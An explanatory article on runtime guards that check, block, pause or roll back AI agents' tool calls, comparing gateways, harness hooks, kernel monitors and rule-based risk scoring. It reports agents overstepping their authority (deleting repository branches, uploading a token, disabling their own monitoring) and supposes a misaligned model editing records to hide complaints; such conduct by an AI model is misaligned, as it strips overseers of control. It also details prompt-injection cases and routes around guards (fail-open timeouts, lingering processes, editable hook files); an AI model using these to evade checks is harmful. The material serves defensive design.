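# Runtime monitoring of AI agent actions: blocking, pausing and rolling back tool calls

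## What a runtime guard is and what it can do to a tool call

A runtime guard is software that checks an AI agent's actions while the agent works. It can let an action run, block it, or hold it until someone decides. Some systems can also undo an action after it has run. Developers need such software because they now connect language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to files, databases, payment systems and mailboxes. A mistake can then delete a table or pay the wrong person, which people can't ignore the way they can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

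### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use, deciding how to reach a goal instead of following a fixed script. In practice, the model works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is done or it needs input from a person.

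A language model can't run that loop alone, because it only produces output for another program to read. That program, the harness, runs the model, passes on the actions the model chooses and brings back the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a harness in this sense. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing a harness and a model together. Some writers use "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and limits the model works under.

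A tool is an operation that the developer makes available to the model. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* gives a weather lookup and a refund for a lost order as examples. The developer describes each tool by its name, purpose and inputs. A tool call is the model's structured request to use a tool, with the inputs filled in. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". However capable the model is, ordinary software has to carry out its request. Every guard that acts before a tool runs depends on this separation between request and execution.

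### One refund, from request to effect

Suppose an online shop has a support agent with four tools, for reading orders, issuing refunds, editing customer records and sending email. A customer writes that a 40-euro lamp never arrived and asks for a refund.

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, together with the descriptions of the four tools.
2. The model produces a call to the order tool. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result: the carrier has reported the parcel lost.
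3. The model produces a second call: refund 40 euros on this order. No money has moved yet. All that exists is a few lines of structured data.
4. The harness hands the call to the shop's payment code, which instructs the payment provider. The provider accepts, and the money leaves the shop's account some time later.
5. The provider's answer goes back through the harness to the model, which then calls the email tool to tell the customer.

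The effect of a call is the change it makes outside the agent, here the refund in the provider's books and the message in the customer's inbox. The agent's report of that change is separate from the effect. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Software can step in at three moments in this sequence. One is between steps 3 and 4, before the call runs. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) call this the commit point, when the agent has proposed the action but the outside world hasn't changed and stopping is still easy. After that, any failure needs some kind of repair.

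A guard can also step in after the tool runs but before its effect is final. For example, an email may wait in an outbox for a minute, or a database may have received a change but not yet made it permanent. A gated effect is one that the runtime deliberately holds back until the rest of the task turns out to be sound. The last chance comes after the effect, such as a completed payment, when software can only detect the problem and try to reverse the effect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and check agents' behavior, also sorts guardrails into before, during and after execution. However, its middle group consists of monitors that track information and state changes, not mechanisms that hold an effect back.

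### Allow, block, pause and roll back

A guard's verdict is its decision on one action. The guard can allow a call, which lets it run, or block it, which prevents it from running. After a block, the agent may try something else. The guard can also pause a call until a person or another check approves or rejects it. Rollback returns the affected systems to an acceptable earlier state after an action has run, so it is not a verdict on a proposed call.

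Real products use other words for much the same set. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) maps each proposed call to allow, prompt or deny, where "prompt" is a pause. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard with four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. A warning doesn't stop the call, so "warn" has the same immediate effect on it as "allow". The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans code the model has written for calls to sensitive tools and, if it finds one, pauses execution until approval is given. Pausing is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted at least one such approval mechanism in 15 production systems, 5 academic papers and 4 plugins.

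A block stops one call but does not undo what came before it. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a rented flat and then deals with the letting agency's own agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly ends the exchange, which protects the user's data but loses the deposit, and nobody asked the user which mattered more. In the shop, blocking the confirmation email does not reverse a refund that went out a second earlier.

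### Why permissions are not enough

Computer systems have long controlled access with permissions, but an agent needs further checks because the same permission can allow both proper and improper actions. The support agent can't do its job without permission to issue refunds, and the permission that lets it refund the lost lamp also lets it refund forty orders that nobody complained about.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, put it this way: fixed permissions describe "what an integration may ever do", which is a different thing from what the current request justifies. A company may have good reasons to let its agent read, export and delete records. A user who asks to see last month's records has given no reason for an export or a deletion. Their remedy is to derive from each request a short-lived certificate that lists what the request covers. They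 state the rule as

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a),

where u is the user's request, a is the application that holds the permissions, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The request can narrow the agent's authority and can never widen it. In their end-to-end trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion. The gate still accepted some authority that it should have refused (between 0.09 and 0.27 on their measure), all of it as drafts that had not run. Removing that remainder made the agent substantially less useful. The weak point, in their own analysis, is the precision of the certificate, that is, the step from an ordinary sentence to an exact limit.

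This step may stay hard. Bhatia and Neuman think the field uses "verified" for two different questions. The first is whether an action would follow the rules, which has a yes-or-no answer that one can confirm afterwards. The second is whether the action would do what the user wanted. They argue that no definitive test for this exists, even in hindsight, because intent has no formal definition and user feedback is a noisy substitute, so a system can only offer an estimate and should label it as one. Zhu and Wang avoid the objection by defining intent as the request the user actually made. That gives the guard something to enforce, but the guard must still interpret the request correctly. For example, a guard can check exactly whether a refund exceeds 100 euros, but whether a particular customer should get that refund is a matter of judgment.

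Permissions also apply to each call separately. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads database records and then updates an item on GitHub, an outside service for software projects. The policy permits each call by itself, but together they could let sensitive data leave the company, so the guard denies the workflow. The support agent could create the same risk by reading a customer record and then sending an email.

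Writing the missing limits into the agent's instructions doesn't help much either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) concludes from one incident that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who steps in once the agent is running may be too late.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. (Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code in which a second model approves or refuses actions in the user's place.) Applied to the shop, they look like this:

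- Overeager help. The agent understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve. Asked to refund one lost parcel, it refunds every order that was on the same van.
- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning how many records, systems or people an action can affect. It edits what it takes for a test record, and the record turns out to be the template for all customers.
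- Prompt injection. Somebody has planted instructions in content that the agent reads. A delivery report attached to a complaint contains a line telling the agent to email the customer list to an outside address.
- A misaligned model. The model pursues a goal of its own. It edits customer records, say, to remove complaints about its own work.

The article lists three examples of the first cause from Anthropic's internal incident log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to migrate a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. Such cases are difficult for a guard because there is no attacker or hostile reasoning to find. The agent's steps look like sensible problem-solving but go beyond what the user authorized.

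The article states that Anthropic did not then see the fourth cause, a model having a goal of its own, in practice. It was written in the period of Claude Opus 4.6, so this may not hold for later models. Anthropic has since announced a study of four cases in which its models got into other organizations' live systems without permission, though a break-in alone doesn't establish that a model had a goal of its own. The guard doesn't have to determine the cause, because Anthropic's defense against all four causes is to block the action. For example, a refund of 4,000 euros for a 40-euro lamp is wrong whatever caused it.

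### A guard on actions is not a filter on text

Many AI products already have a safety filter that classifies the text going into and out of the model as acceptable or not. Yang explains that this doesn't cover actions. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, classifies a command that erases a disk by the text around it, without accounting for the fact that the command can't be reversed. In the shop, "Your refund is on its way" is a polite sentence whether the refund was for 40 euros or 40,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need checks on a call's arguments, the state of the execution and later effects, as well as on text.

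A model can refuse a harmful request in its text and still carry out the forbidden action through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in all six models they tested, and 219 cases remained even when the instructions stressed safety, though that count doesn't give the rate. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, comes closer to a rate. In the worst cases, the gap between refusals in text and behavior with tools reached 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind a refusal was weaker when the model was selecting an action. Artificially restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five.

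Cartagena and Teixeira also tried enforcing rules from outside the model while it ran. This reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. Such a guard therefore seems to limit the damage without making the agent behave better, and it has to work every time.

### GoEX: check the result instead of the plan

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for relying on rollback in *GoEX*, a proposal from Berkeley for a program that executes the actions of language models. At the time, people typically checked a model's code or commands before running them, which the team called "pre-facto validation". They objected that reading code is notoriously difficult, and argued that it is often much easier to let the action run, look at what happened and revert it if it's wrong ("post-facto validation"). They compared this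 to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but granted that the reverse may be true for an audit report.

Running a tool call before checking it is reckless unless something limits the harm, and GoEX has two ways to do that. Undo reverses an action, for instance by deleting a message the agent posted in a chat channel. Damage confinement handles actions that can't be undone by limiting in advance what the agent can reach. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. GoEX implemented confinement crudely, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request and releasing only that service's credentials, so a request to send a chat message would not give the agent access to the user's bank account.

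The proposal does not fully handle its own running example, in which an assistant that is supposed to email the user's boss sends a sensitive message to the wrong person instead. Undo can't help because, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can unsend an email after a short time. That leaves confinement, which limits the agent's permissions, but an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong one. Patil and colleagues also observe that whether undo is possible often depends on how much access the runtime has to the system. With full control of a file system or a database, it can restore an earlier state. With a mailbox on someone else's service, it may have to save its own copy of a message before deleting it.

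GoEX also warns that feedback on an agent's action may arrive late, when other work already builds on the result. Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize, without data, that easy, reliable recovery would tempt developers to weaken the checks that come before an action. GoEX is a design with working code, but it argues for post-facto validation without measuring how often people who look only at the result catch the mistake.

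## Where the guard sits and which actions it cannot see

A guard can check an action before it runs only if the action passes through the point where the guard sits. Developers mostly place the guard between the harness and the tools, inside the harness, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file or use the network. A guard in the harness has information about which tool the agent called and why. In the kernel, it can detect far more actions but gets much less information about each one.

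### A gateway between the harness and the tools

Many tools run as separate programs, called tool servers, which the harness contacts over a network or a local connection. A gateway is a program that sits between the harness and the tool servers. It applies the company's rules to each call it receives, then passes the call on or refuses it. In the shop, a gateway could read the whole refund request, including the order number and the amount.

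Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, gives a guard a similar view by sending each call to an outside checker. The checker can be Microsoft's security product, Defender, which Microsoft (2026) describes as deciding on every tool call before it runs. According to Microsoft's instructions for developers, a checker receives the user's message, the proposed inputs and, where available, the recent chat, the results of earlier tools and the agent's reason for choosing this one. In their example, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the proposed email has the right address in the "to" field but a hacker's address in the "bcc" field. The conversation looks normal, but the checker blocks the call because it can also see the inputs.

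This detail doesn't help when an action bypasses the guard. The same harness may start a tool server on its own machine and talk to it directly, or the agent's code may open a network connection itself. In Copilot Studio, older "classic" agents skip the outside checker, according to Microsoft's documentation.

Even a call that the gateway reads in full may not reveal everything the tool will do. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. The call contains only a file path and some text, but the tool's code also sends the tool's name and the text's length to a metrics service, which could leak information if the text is confidential. They propose analyzing the tool's code in advance, listing its possible effects and comparing that list with the policy whenever the agent calls the tool.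 Small sandboxes inside the tool then limit each effect, for example to writing in one folder. A prototype tried on one real tool server found effects that no sandbox covered.

### A hook or policy engine inside the harness

A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. Because the harness handles every tool call, a hook can cover local tools that a gateway would miss. In Claude Code, a hook receives the tool's name, its inputs, the working folder and the location of the conversation record. According to Anthropic's documentation, the same hooks also run for subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts.

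The developer still has to attach the hook to the right tools. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Markus Eisele describes getting this wrong in October 2026. He wanted a programming agent to change a web application's code but not its configuration, so he wrote a hook to check the location of every edit. The agent made two edits and the test passed, but neither edit had gone through the hook, because he had attached it to `write_file` and the agent had used `apply_diff`, a different editing tool. Nothing harmful happened. When he extended the hook to four editing tools, it blocked a permitted edit because the tool's inputs did not match the documented format. Even after he fixed that, the hook did not cover shell commands, which can also change files.

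Patterns can fail in the same way as tool names. A Claude Code hook can run only for certain shell commands, such as those that delete files. Anthropic calls this filter best-effort and recommends the separate permission system for a firm refusal. There can also be gaps in time. Agents that run on Cursor's servers sometimes begin in a read-only environment, and Cursor's *Hooks* states that hooks don't run during those first turns. (Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents.)

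A policy engine inside the harness does much the same job as a hook, but it evaluates written rules instead of running the developer's own script.

### Monitoring in the kernel

These requests all go to the kernel, so a monitor there can observe nearly everything the agent's programs do, even when the agent's code started them without a tool call.

A kernel monitor records which process opened a file or contacted an address, but not the tool or user request behind it or the content of any messages. Its records also include activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. In the shop, it could record a connection to the payment provider but couldn't tell a refund of 40 euros from one of 4,000.

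### guardscope: 15 paths and eight designs

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) made this trade-off measurable. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, which the researchers drew from real harnesses and discussed with two AI models. It also describes eight designs, from no guard to a guard in the kernel, and derives what should happen on each path under each design.

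An action is "checked" if it passes through a point where the guard makes a decision. It is "bypassed" if it passes through no such point and nothing else stops it. It is "prevented" if something outside the guard's policy stops it, such as a network filter that blocks all connections except those to the gateway. A few outcomes are "conditional" because they depend on how a company connects its systems. "Checked" doesn't mean that the guard decides correctly, so a guard that approved everything would get the same score as a good one.

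The table counts the paths that each design checks or prevents, without the conditional ones.

| Design | What the guard can read | Paths checked | Paths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's protocol | Full content of the calls routed through it | 1 | 0 |
| The same gateway, with other outgoing connections blocked | The same | 1 | 1 |
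| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | The same | 3 | 1 |
| The harness's own permission checks | Tool name, inputs, session | 5 | 0 |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | Tool name, inputs, session, routed calls | 5 | 0 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Input values | 5 | 0 |
| Guard in the kernel | File paths, network addresses, process history | 13 | 0 |

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission checks gives the guard more to read but no additional paths. Five paths bypass every design below the kernel, so combining those designs doesn't help with them:

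- file or network operations that a tool's code carries out inside the harness process;
- requests to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on;
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler or another background service;
- processes that keep running after their tool call has returned;
- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness.

The first of these depends on what counts as the action. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can run before an edit. The hook can read the edit request but doesn't observe the operations that the tool's code then performs. Those operations might differ from the request, as with the hidden metrics that Adam and colleagues describe.

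### What the guardscope test measured

Toyoda and colleagues then ran the designs with real guards, including one from Microsoft. A script replayed the same 15 actions through a harness called Pi, with no language model involved, so that every run was identical. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. The team compared this record with the guard's log to catch any action that was logged as refused but had actually run. Before each measurement, they checked that the guard refused one forbidden action, because a guard that was still starting up would look like one that misses actions.

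The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to a local server, direct operations by a tool's code, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis of the designs. These 11 include four of the five paths said to bypass everything below the kernel.

Seven of the 15 actions in the test were tool calls, and the harness's permission checks combined with a gateway covered all seven. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened connections or accessed credentials, and all took effect without any check. Blocking outgoing connections stopped the two that used the network directly. With the plain gateway design, a second harness, OpenClaw, produced the same counts as Pi.

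The kernel guard, ActPlane, did almost the reverse. It checked seven actions and stopped one of them. It missed eight, which were all seven tool calls and a network message of a type it doesn't intercept. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most a kernel guard could cover, and how many a real one covers depends on which operations its developers chose to intercept. ActPlane was also harder to install, because it failed to load on two other kernel versions the team tried.

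The two guards covered 14 of the 15 actions between them, although the team ran them separately. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a check in the harness with monitoring in the kernel. They classified products largely from documentation, and most of those products use one of the designs with narrower coverage.

### A process that keeps running after its call

Suppose the shop has a second agent that maintains its website and can run shell commands. The agent asks to start a program that copies every new file in one folder to a backup server. A guard in the harness checks the command and allows it. The call returns within a second with a message that the program has started.

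At midnight, another system exports the customer list into that folder, and the program, which is still running, copies the list to the backup server. The agent makes no tool call then, so the harness has nothing to send to the guard. Blocking the agent's later calls wouldn't stop the program. A kernel monitor could detect the file access and the connection, and the process history might link them to the agent. But the monitor would have to recognize an ordinary-looking copy as a leak.

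An ordinary command is easier to monitor because it finishes before its call returns, so the check on the call covers the whole time it runs. Jobs handed to a scheduler are even harder, because the scheduler starts them later as its own processes. These don't descend from the harness, so a monitor that follows the harness's processes won't connect them to the agent. For both kinds of delayed action, a guard in the harness can act only when the agent asks to start the program or submit the job. The midnight example follows from guardscope's analysis of the designs, since its test included no process that outlived its call.

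### When the guard is slow or down

A guard is a program, so it can crash, lose its connection or take too long. When that happens, it fails open if the tool call runs anyway and fails closed if the call doesn't run.

Copilot Studio waits one second for the checker's decision and fails open by default. In Microsoft's documentation, which still marks the feature as a preview, the default setting for a late checker or an error is "Allow the agent to respond", but an administrator can choose "Block the query" instead. The same documentation also states, without mentioning this choice, that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, and Microsoft's developer instructions state the same. Pangea, a security company whose product connects to Copilot Studio, documents that the platform applies whichever error setting the administrator chose. So the setting probably covers timeouts too,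 but a company that relies on it should test what happens when the checker is late.

Claude Code allows much longer by default, giving a hook that runs a command or contacts a web service 600 seconds to finish before a tool call. If the hook fails or times out, the call normally continues to the usual permission checks, which may still stop it. Anthropic warns that a mistyped file name will keep a hook from running. A script that exits with code 1, the usual Unix failure code, doesn't block the call either, because only code 2 does. Developers can reverse this default for each hook by setting `onFailure` to "block".

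Cursor also lets the action proceed when a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid data, unless the developer sets `failClosed`. One user found that a command the hook should have blocked ran because the hook's response was badly formatted. The reply in the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook* conceded that for security hooks "fail-open behavior is the wrong default". Cisco's *Fail modes* describes separate settings in the company's guard, DefenseClaw, for when the guard can't be reached and when it returns a bad response. Both fail open by default, so an administrator who changes only one is still exposed to the other failure.

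These defaults probably exist because a guard that fails closed can also stop the agent from working. If the shop's guard crashes, no customer gets a refund until somebody repairs it. Failing open keeps the shop running but removes the check without anyone deciding to. It also gives an attacker a second way past the guard, since slowing it down may work as well as fooling it.

A faster guard is less likely to time out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) reports a median delay of 67.6 milliseconds per call for OATS, a guard that classifies commands by fixed rules, and 95% of calls took no more than 81.1 milliseconds. That is far below Copilot Studio's limit, though OATS ran on the same laptop as the hook, so there was no network delay. Claude Code and Cursor also let developers choose the failure behavior for each hook. The shop could fail closed for refunds and fail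 open for order lookups, where a missed check does less harm. Microsoft's setting applies to a whole environment, which may contain both kinds of tool.

### Keeping the guard out of the agent's reach

An agent can also disable a guard by changing it. OATS runs as a hook on a machine where the agent can execute shell commands. Taneja and Weber assume that nothing alters the entry in the agent's configuration that activates the hook, the guard's program, or its record of earlier decisions, but they admit that OATS doesn't protect any of these from the agent. An agent with shell access could edit the configuration, or use a tool by a route that the hook doesn't cover.

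OATS signs its records with a key that the operator holds, and each record refers to the one before it. If someone edits the history, the signatures no longer match, but this doesn't keep an agent from disabling the guard for its next action. Taneja and Weber conclude that a locally installed hook needs operating-system protection, which OATS doesn't provide.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring in two incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

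Claude Code and Cursor can both read hooks from a file in the project folder, which the agent is there to edit, and both normally reload the file when it changes. A company can install its hooks centrally instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, no user or project setting in Claude Code can switch off hooks that an administrator manages. Cursor supports company-wide hooks in a system folder outside the project. A system folder protects the hooks only if the agent's account can't write to it, so an agent that runs with administrator rights could still change them.

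A guard on another machine is harder to tamper with, whether it is a gateway or an outside checker like Copilot Studio's, but the agent may still be able to go around it. For a gateway, the company can block all other outgoing connections, as in two of the guardscope designs. The shop could also store its payment account key only on the gateway, so that a refund request sent by any other route would lack a valid key.

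## Scoring an action with fixed rules

Checking a tool call against fixed rules takes less compute than the guard's other ways of deciding on it. Fixed rules are ordinary code that always gives the same verdict for the same input. A rule can set a limit, such as no refunds above 100 euros, or it can score a call's risk and compare the score with a threshold.

### What the rules rate

Most ratings use some of the six dimensions below. The tool call usually contains only part of the information a guard needs to assess them.

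| Dimension | What the call shows | What needs context |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the effect | The operation: read, change, delete, send, pay | Whether the record is a test entry or the template for all customers |
| Reversibility | Sometimes, as with a draft and a sent email | Whether a backup exists |
| Blast radius | The number of records or recipients, if the call lists them | How many records a search condition matches |
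| Sensitivity of the data | Recognizable formats, such as card numbers | What an attached file contains |
| Destination | The address | Whether the address belongs to the company, a partner or a stranger |
| Authorization | Almost nothing | What the user asked for and what company policy allows |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds two factors, signs that untrusted content influenced the call and departures from the agent's usual sequence or volume of calls. A guard can rate these only if it keeps a history.

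Tool developers can supply some of the missing information. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool server declare whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. If the developer declares nothing, each property defaults to the riskier answer. These declarations are only hints, and a harness must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server could label a deletion tool as read-only.

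A fixed rule can also look up the context itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested rules that query the database before each change, for example to check whether a reservation can be cancelled. In simulated airline customer service, the rules prevented a meaningful part of the failures in which the agent silently leaves wrong data behind. A similar rule in the shop could confirm that the carrier reported the parcel lost before the agent issues any refund.

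### The mean, the maximum and what each costs

Suppose the shop's website agent tries to delete every product photo to free up disk space. The guard rates the call from 0 to 10 on four dimensions and blocks it if the combined score reaches 7. The deletion scores 9 for blast radius and 10 for irreversibility, because there is no backup. It scores 2 for data sensitivity, because the photos are public, and 3 for doubt about authorization, because the user asked for a clean-up.

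The mean is (9 + 10 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 6, so the deletion runs. The maximum is 10, so a guard that uses the maximum blocks the deletion. The mean is the wrong choice here because low scores offset high ones, even though deleted photos are no easier to recover when they were public.

Averages are common all the same. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a weighted one. Leaving aside their weights for different contexts, it is

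γ = 100 × Σ(u × s) / Σu,

where s is the score in one dimension, from 0 to 1, and u is that dimension's weight. In their sample thresholds, an action below 30 runs automatically and one above 60 goes to a person. With equal weights, the photo deletion lands exactly on 60, and one point less in any dimension would keep it out of the top band. They noticed the problem and added a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread. The deletion gets about 71 out of 100 on it, which is a signal to look at the individual scores. That helps only if the guard acts on the second number as well. A language model also supplies the scores in their design, so only the arithmetic is fixed.

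The score in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) has the same weakness. It rates skills (packages of instructions that an agent can install) from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, then scales the weighted sum to a maximum of 10. A skill with the worst marks for irreversibility and blast radius, and zeros on the other three dimensions, gets 3.9.

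A sum without an upper limit can rate an agent with many harmless tools as riskier than an agent with one dangerous tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which rates whole agents, weights each tool from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible change such as a wire transfer. With a plain sum, an agent with 40 harmless lookup tools would score 20, and one with a single wire-transfer tool would score 5. The paper therefore uses a bounded sum instead.

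Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, worked out exactly when a weighted total can override a refusal. Suppose each check adds its weight to the total if it fully approves the action and adds nothing if it refuses, and the action runs once the total reaches a threshold τ. The other checks can then outvote a refusal if and only if

τ ≤ L*,

where L* is the highest total possible when one check refuses. With three checks of weight 1, L* is 2. At a threshold of 2, two approvals outvote a refusal, but at 2.5 every refusal is final. Besanson also ran 264 combinations of weights and thresholds against all 98 sets of verdicts in which at least one of three checks stops the action. The worst combination let 48 of them through, while taking the strictest verdict let through none.

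A weighted total can therefore be safe if the threshold is strict enough, but a strict threshold also blocks lower-risk actions. For a single 10 to always block an action under the shop's mean of four scores, the threshold would have to drop from 7 to 2.5. That would also block an action that scores a mild 3 in every dimension.

With the maximum, however, a mistake in any one dimension is enough to stop a harmless action. If six independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions, a guard that blocks on any flag stops about 11% of them. The maximum also ignores how risks add up, so an action with four scores of 6 passes, although one that is fairly risky in every respect may deserve a second look.

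A sensible compromise is to keep hard limits out of the risk score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends an exact check for rules without exceptions, such as a ban on sending personal data externally without approval. The score then determines only whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging. Similarly, in *AIRGuard* (2026), a risk estimate can make the guard's response stricter but can never permit an action that the task or policy didn't authorize.

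Another option is a floor, a minimum risk level that other factors can raise but not lower. Yang used a written procedure of this kind to label the test cases for AgentTrust, the guard with four verdicts. An action starts at "high" risk if undoing it requires outside help, such as a backup. Wider scope and the use of passwords or keys raise the level further, and "high" or above normally means a block. Under this procedure, the photo deletion would start at "high" despite its low score for data sensitivity.

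Some guards change a call instead of refusing it, for example by reducing a purchase until it fits the budget. Besanson points out that the other checks were done on the original call, which will never run, so the guard must repeat them all on the new version. In 86 of 243 test cases, the result of applying two corrections depended on which came first.

### OATS: the most severe match wins

OATS, the guard from Taneja and Weber, applies the maximum without any numerical scores. It sorts each action into one of 33 consequence classes, which describe what the action would do, such as writing documentation, reading credentials or destroying data. For a shell command it works like this:

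1. The hook passes the text of the command to the resolver, the component that assigns the class. The resolver reads nothing else, so neither reassuring documentation nor the agent's past record can influence the class.
2. The resolver compares the command with the pattern for each class. A suspicious word counts only in a position where it would affect what the command does. Earlier versions were looser and treated a web address in nearby text as part of an installation command.
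3. If several classes match, the resolver picks the most severe one according to a published ranking.
4. If none matches, the command goes into a general class for shell commands. In an earlier version, unmatched commands got no class and ran unchecked.
5. OATS turns the class into a verdict, using a record of what people approved before. Thirteen of the 33 classes never become automatic, however good that record is.

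The decision doesn't use a language model. The product includes a small one, but only to describe the change after the verdict. Taneja and Weber kept it out of the decision because an attacker could write text to manipulate it. As a check, they classified 200 commands in two installations with different histories, and each command got the same class in both.

Identical answers can still be wrong, so Taneja and Weber also built a benchmark of commands rewritten to look different but do the same thing. It has 59 rewritten commands, produced with eight techniques, and five unchanged ones as controls. OATS assigned a sufficiently severe class to 75% of the rewritten commands. If each technique counts equally, the figure drops to 52%, because the techniques that OATS handled perfectly produced the most cases. Taneja and Weber present the lower figure as their main result.

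OATS missed every case in which the danger was spread over several commands because its rules, like ordinary permissions, check each command separately. Better patterns wouldn't fix this, since the resolver would have to keep track of earlier commands. An agent can cause the problem without being hostile. In one trial, an agent whose one-step installation had failed split it into separate steps without being prompted to.

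Taneja and Weber also ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 on 53 skills whose documentation called for an action in one of the 13 classes. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the skills, and OATS held or blocked it every time. This result is encouraging, but the count probably leaves out any forbidden action that the resolver put in a milder class. OATS interrupted the agent 170 times in the same run, and 145 of those interruptions were for commands in the general class, which is the default. Taneja and Weber's company sells OATS, and outsiders can run the resolver but not read its patterns.

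### Aegis and AgentTrust: libraries of known dangers

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a guard that checks all kinds of tool calls in three stages. It first collects all the text in the call's inputs, including deeply nested text, and marks the call as suspicious if there is too much to collect. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, sensitive files and personal data. Finally, it checks the call against the company's own policies. The guard blocks calls that violate a policy and pauses calls with a high risk rating. In one example, it pauses an email because the body contains a social security number.

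In the team's tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries that used "or" in a way that resembles an attack. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would be wrongly stopped about 12 times. The attack result is weaker evidence than it looks because the team selected known types of attack, for which it could write patterns. The team acknowledges that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of similar attacks, blocking them all couldn't rule out a miss rate of about 6%.

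Pattern matching also catches few ordinary mistakes. A refund of 4,000 euros for a 40-euro lamp contains no suspicious text, so Aegis would stop it only if the shop had written a policy with a refund limit.

AgentTrust has a larger library, with 170 rules, and also takes the most severe match. Before matching, it rewrites disguised commands into plainer forms and checks every version. Yang tested it on two sets of labeled actions and reported the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Yang's false-positive rate also counts harmless actions that got only a warning.

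| Test | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 actions, AgentTrust | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 300 actions, simple list of 50 patterns | 88.4% | 0% |
| 630 actions, AgentTrust | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| 630 actions, AgentTrust without the rewriting step | 15.7% | not given |

The simple list shows how little a handful of patterns catches. AgentTrust's own figures are probably too favorable, because Yang used the 300 actions to develop the rules. Version 0.2, with 22 rules, gave the right verdict on 44% of them, and the next version, with 68 rules, on 94%. Yang wrote the 630 actions after freezing the rules, but then added rules for actions that AgentTrust had missed and kept those actions in the test. Yang acknowledges that this isn't a test on unseen cases. The same person wrote the guard and assigned the correct answers for the 300 actions. Adding a language model as a second judge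 cut the false-negative rate on those actions to 0.8% but raised the false-positive rate to 9.0%.

AgentTrust tries to detect danger spread over several actions, which OATS can't do. It keeps a history of the session and checks it for seven known sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out. Switching this component off changed no error rate in either test. But both tests presented each action separately, so no sequence could form, and the results don't show whether the component works.

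### POLAR: a graded score for reversibility

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a single dimension, reversibility, and give it a finer scale. Before the agent starts, a person lists how the effect of each tool could be reversed and assigns each entry a confidence w of up to 1. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a way back in this list and scores each step of it:

- An exact reversal scores w.
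- A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds at the moment, and 0 otherwise.
- A partial remedy that leaves a cost, such as a fee, scores w × (1 − loss).
- An effect that uses something up for good, or that leaves the system like a sent email, scores 0.

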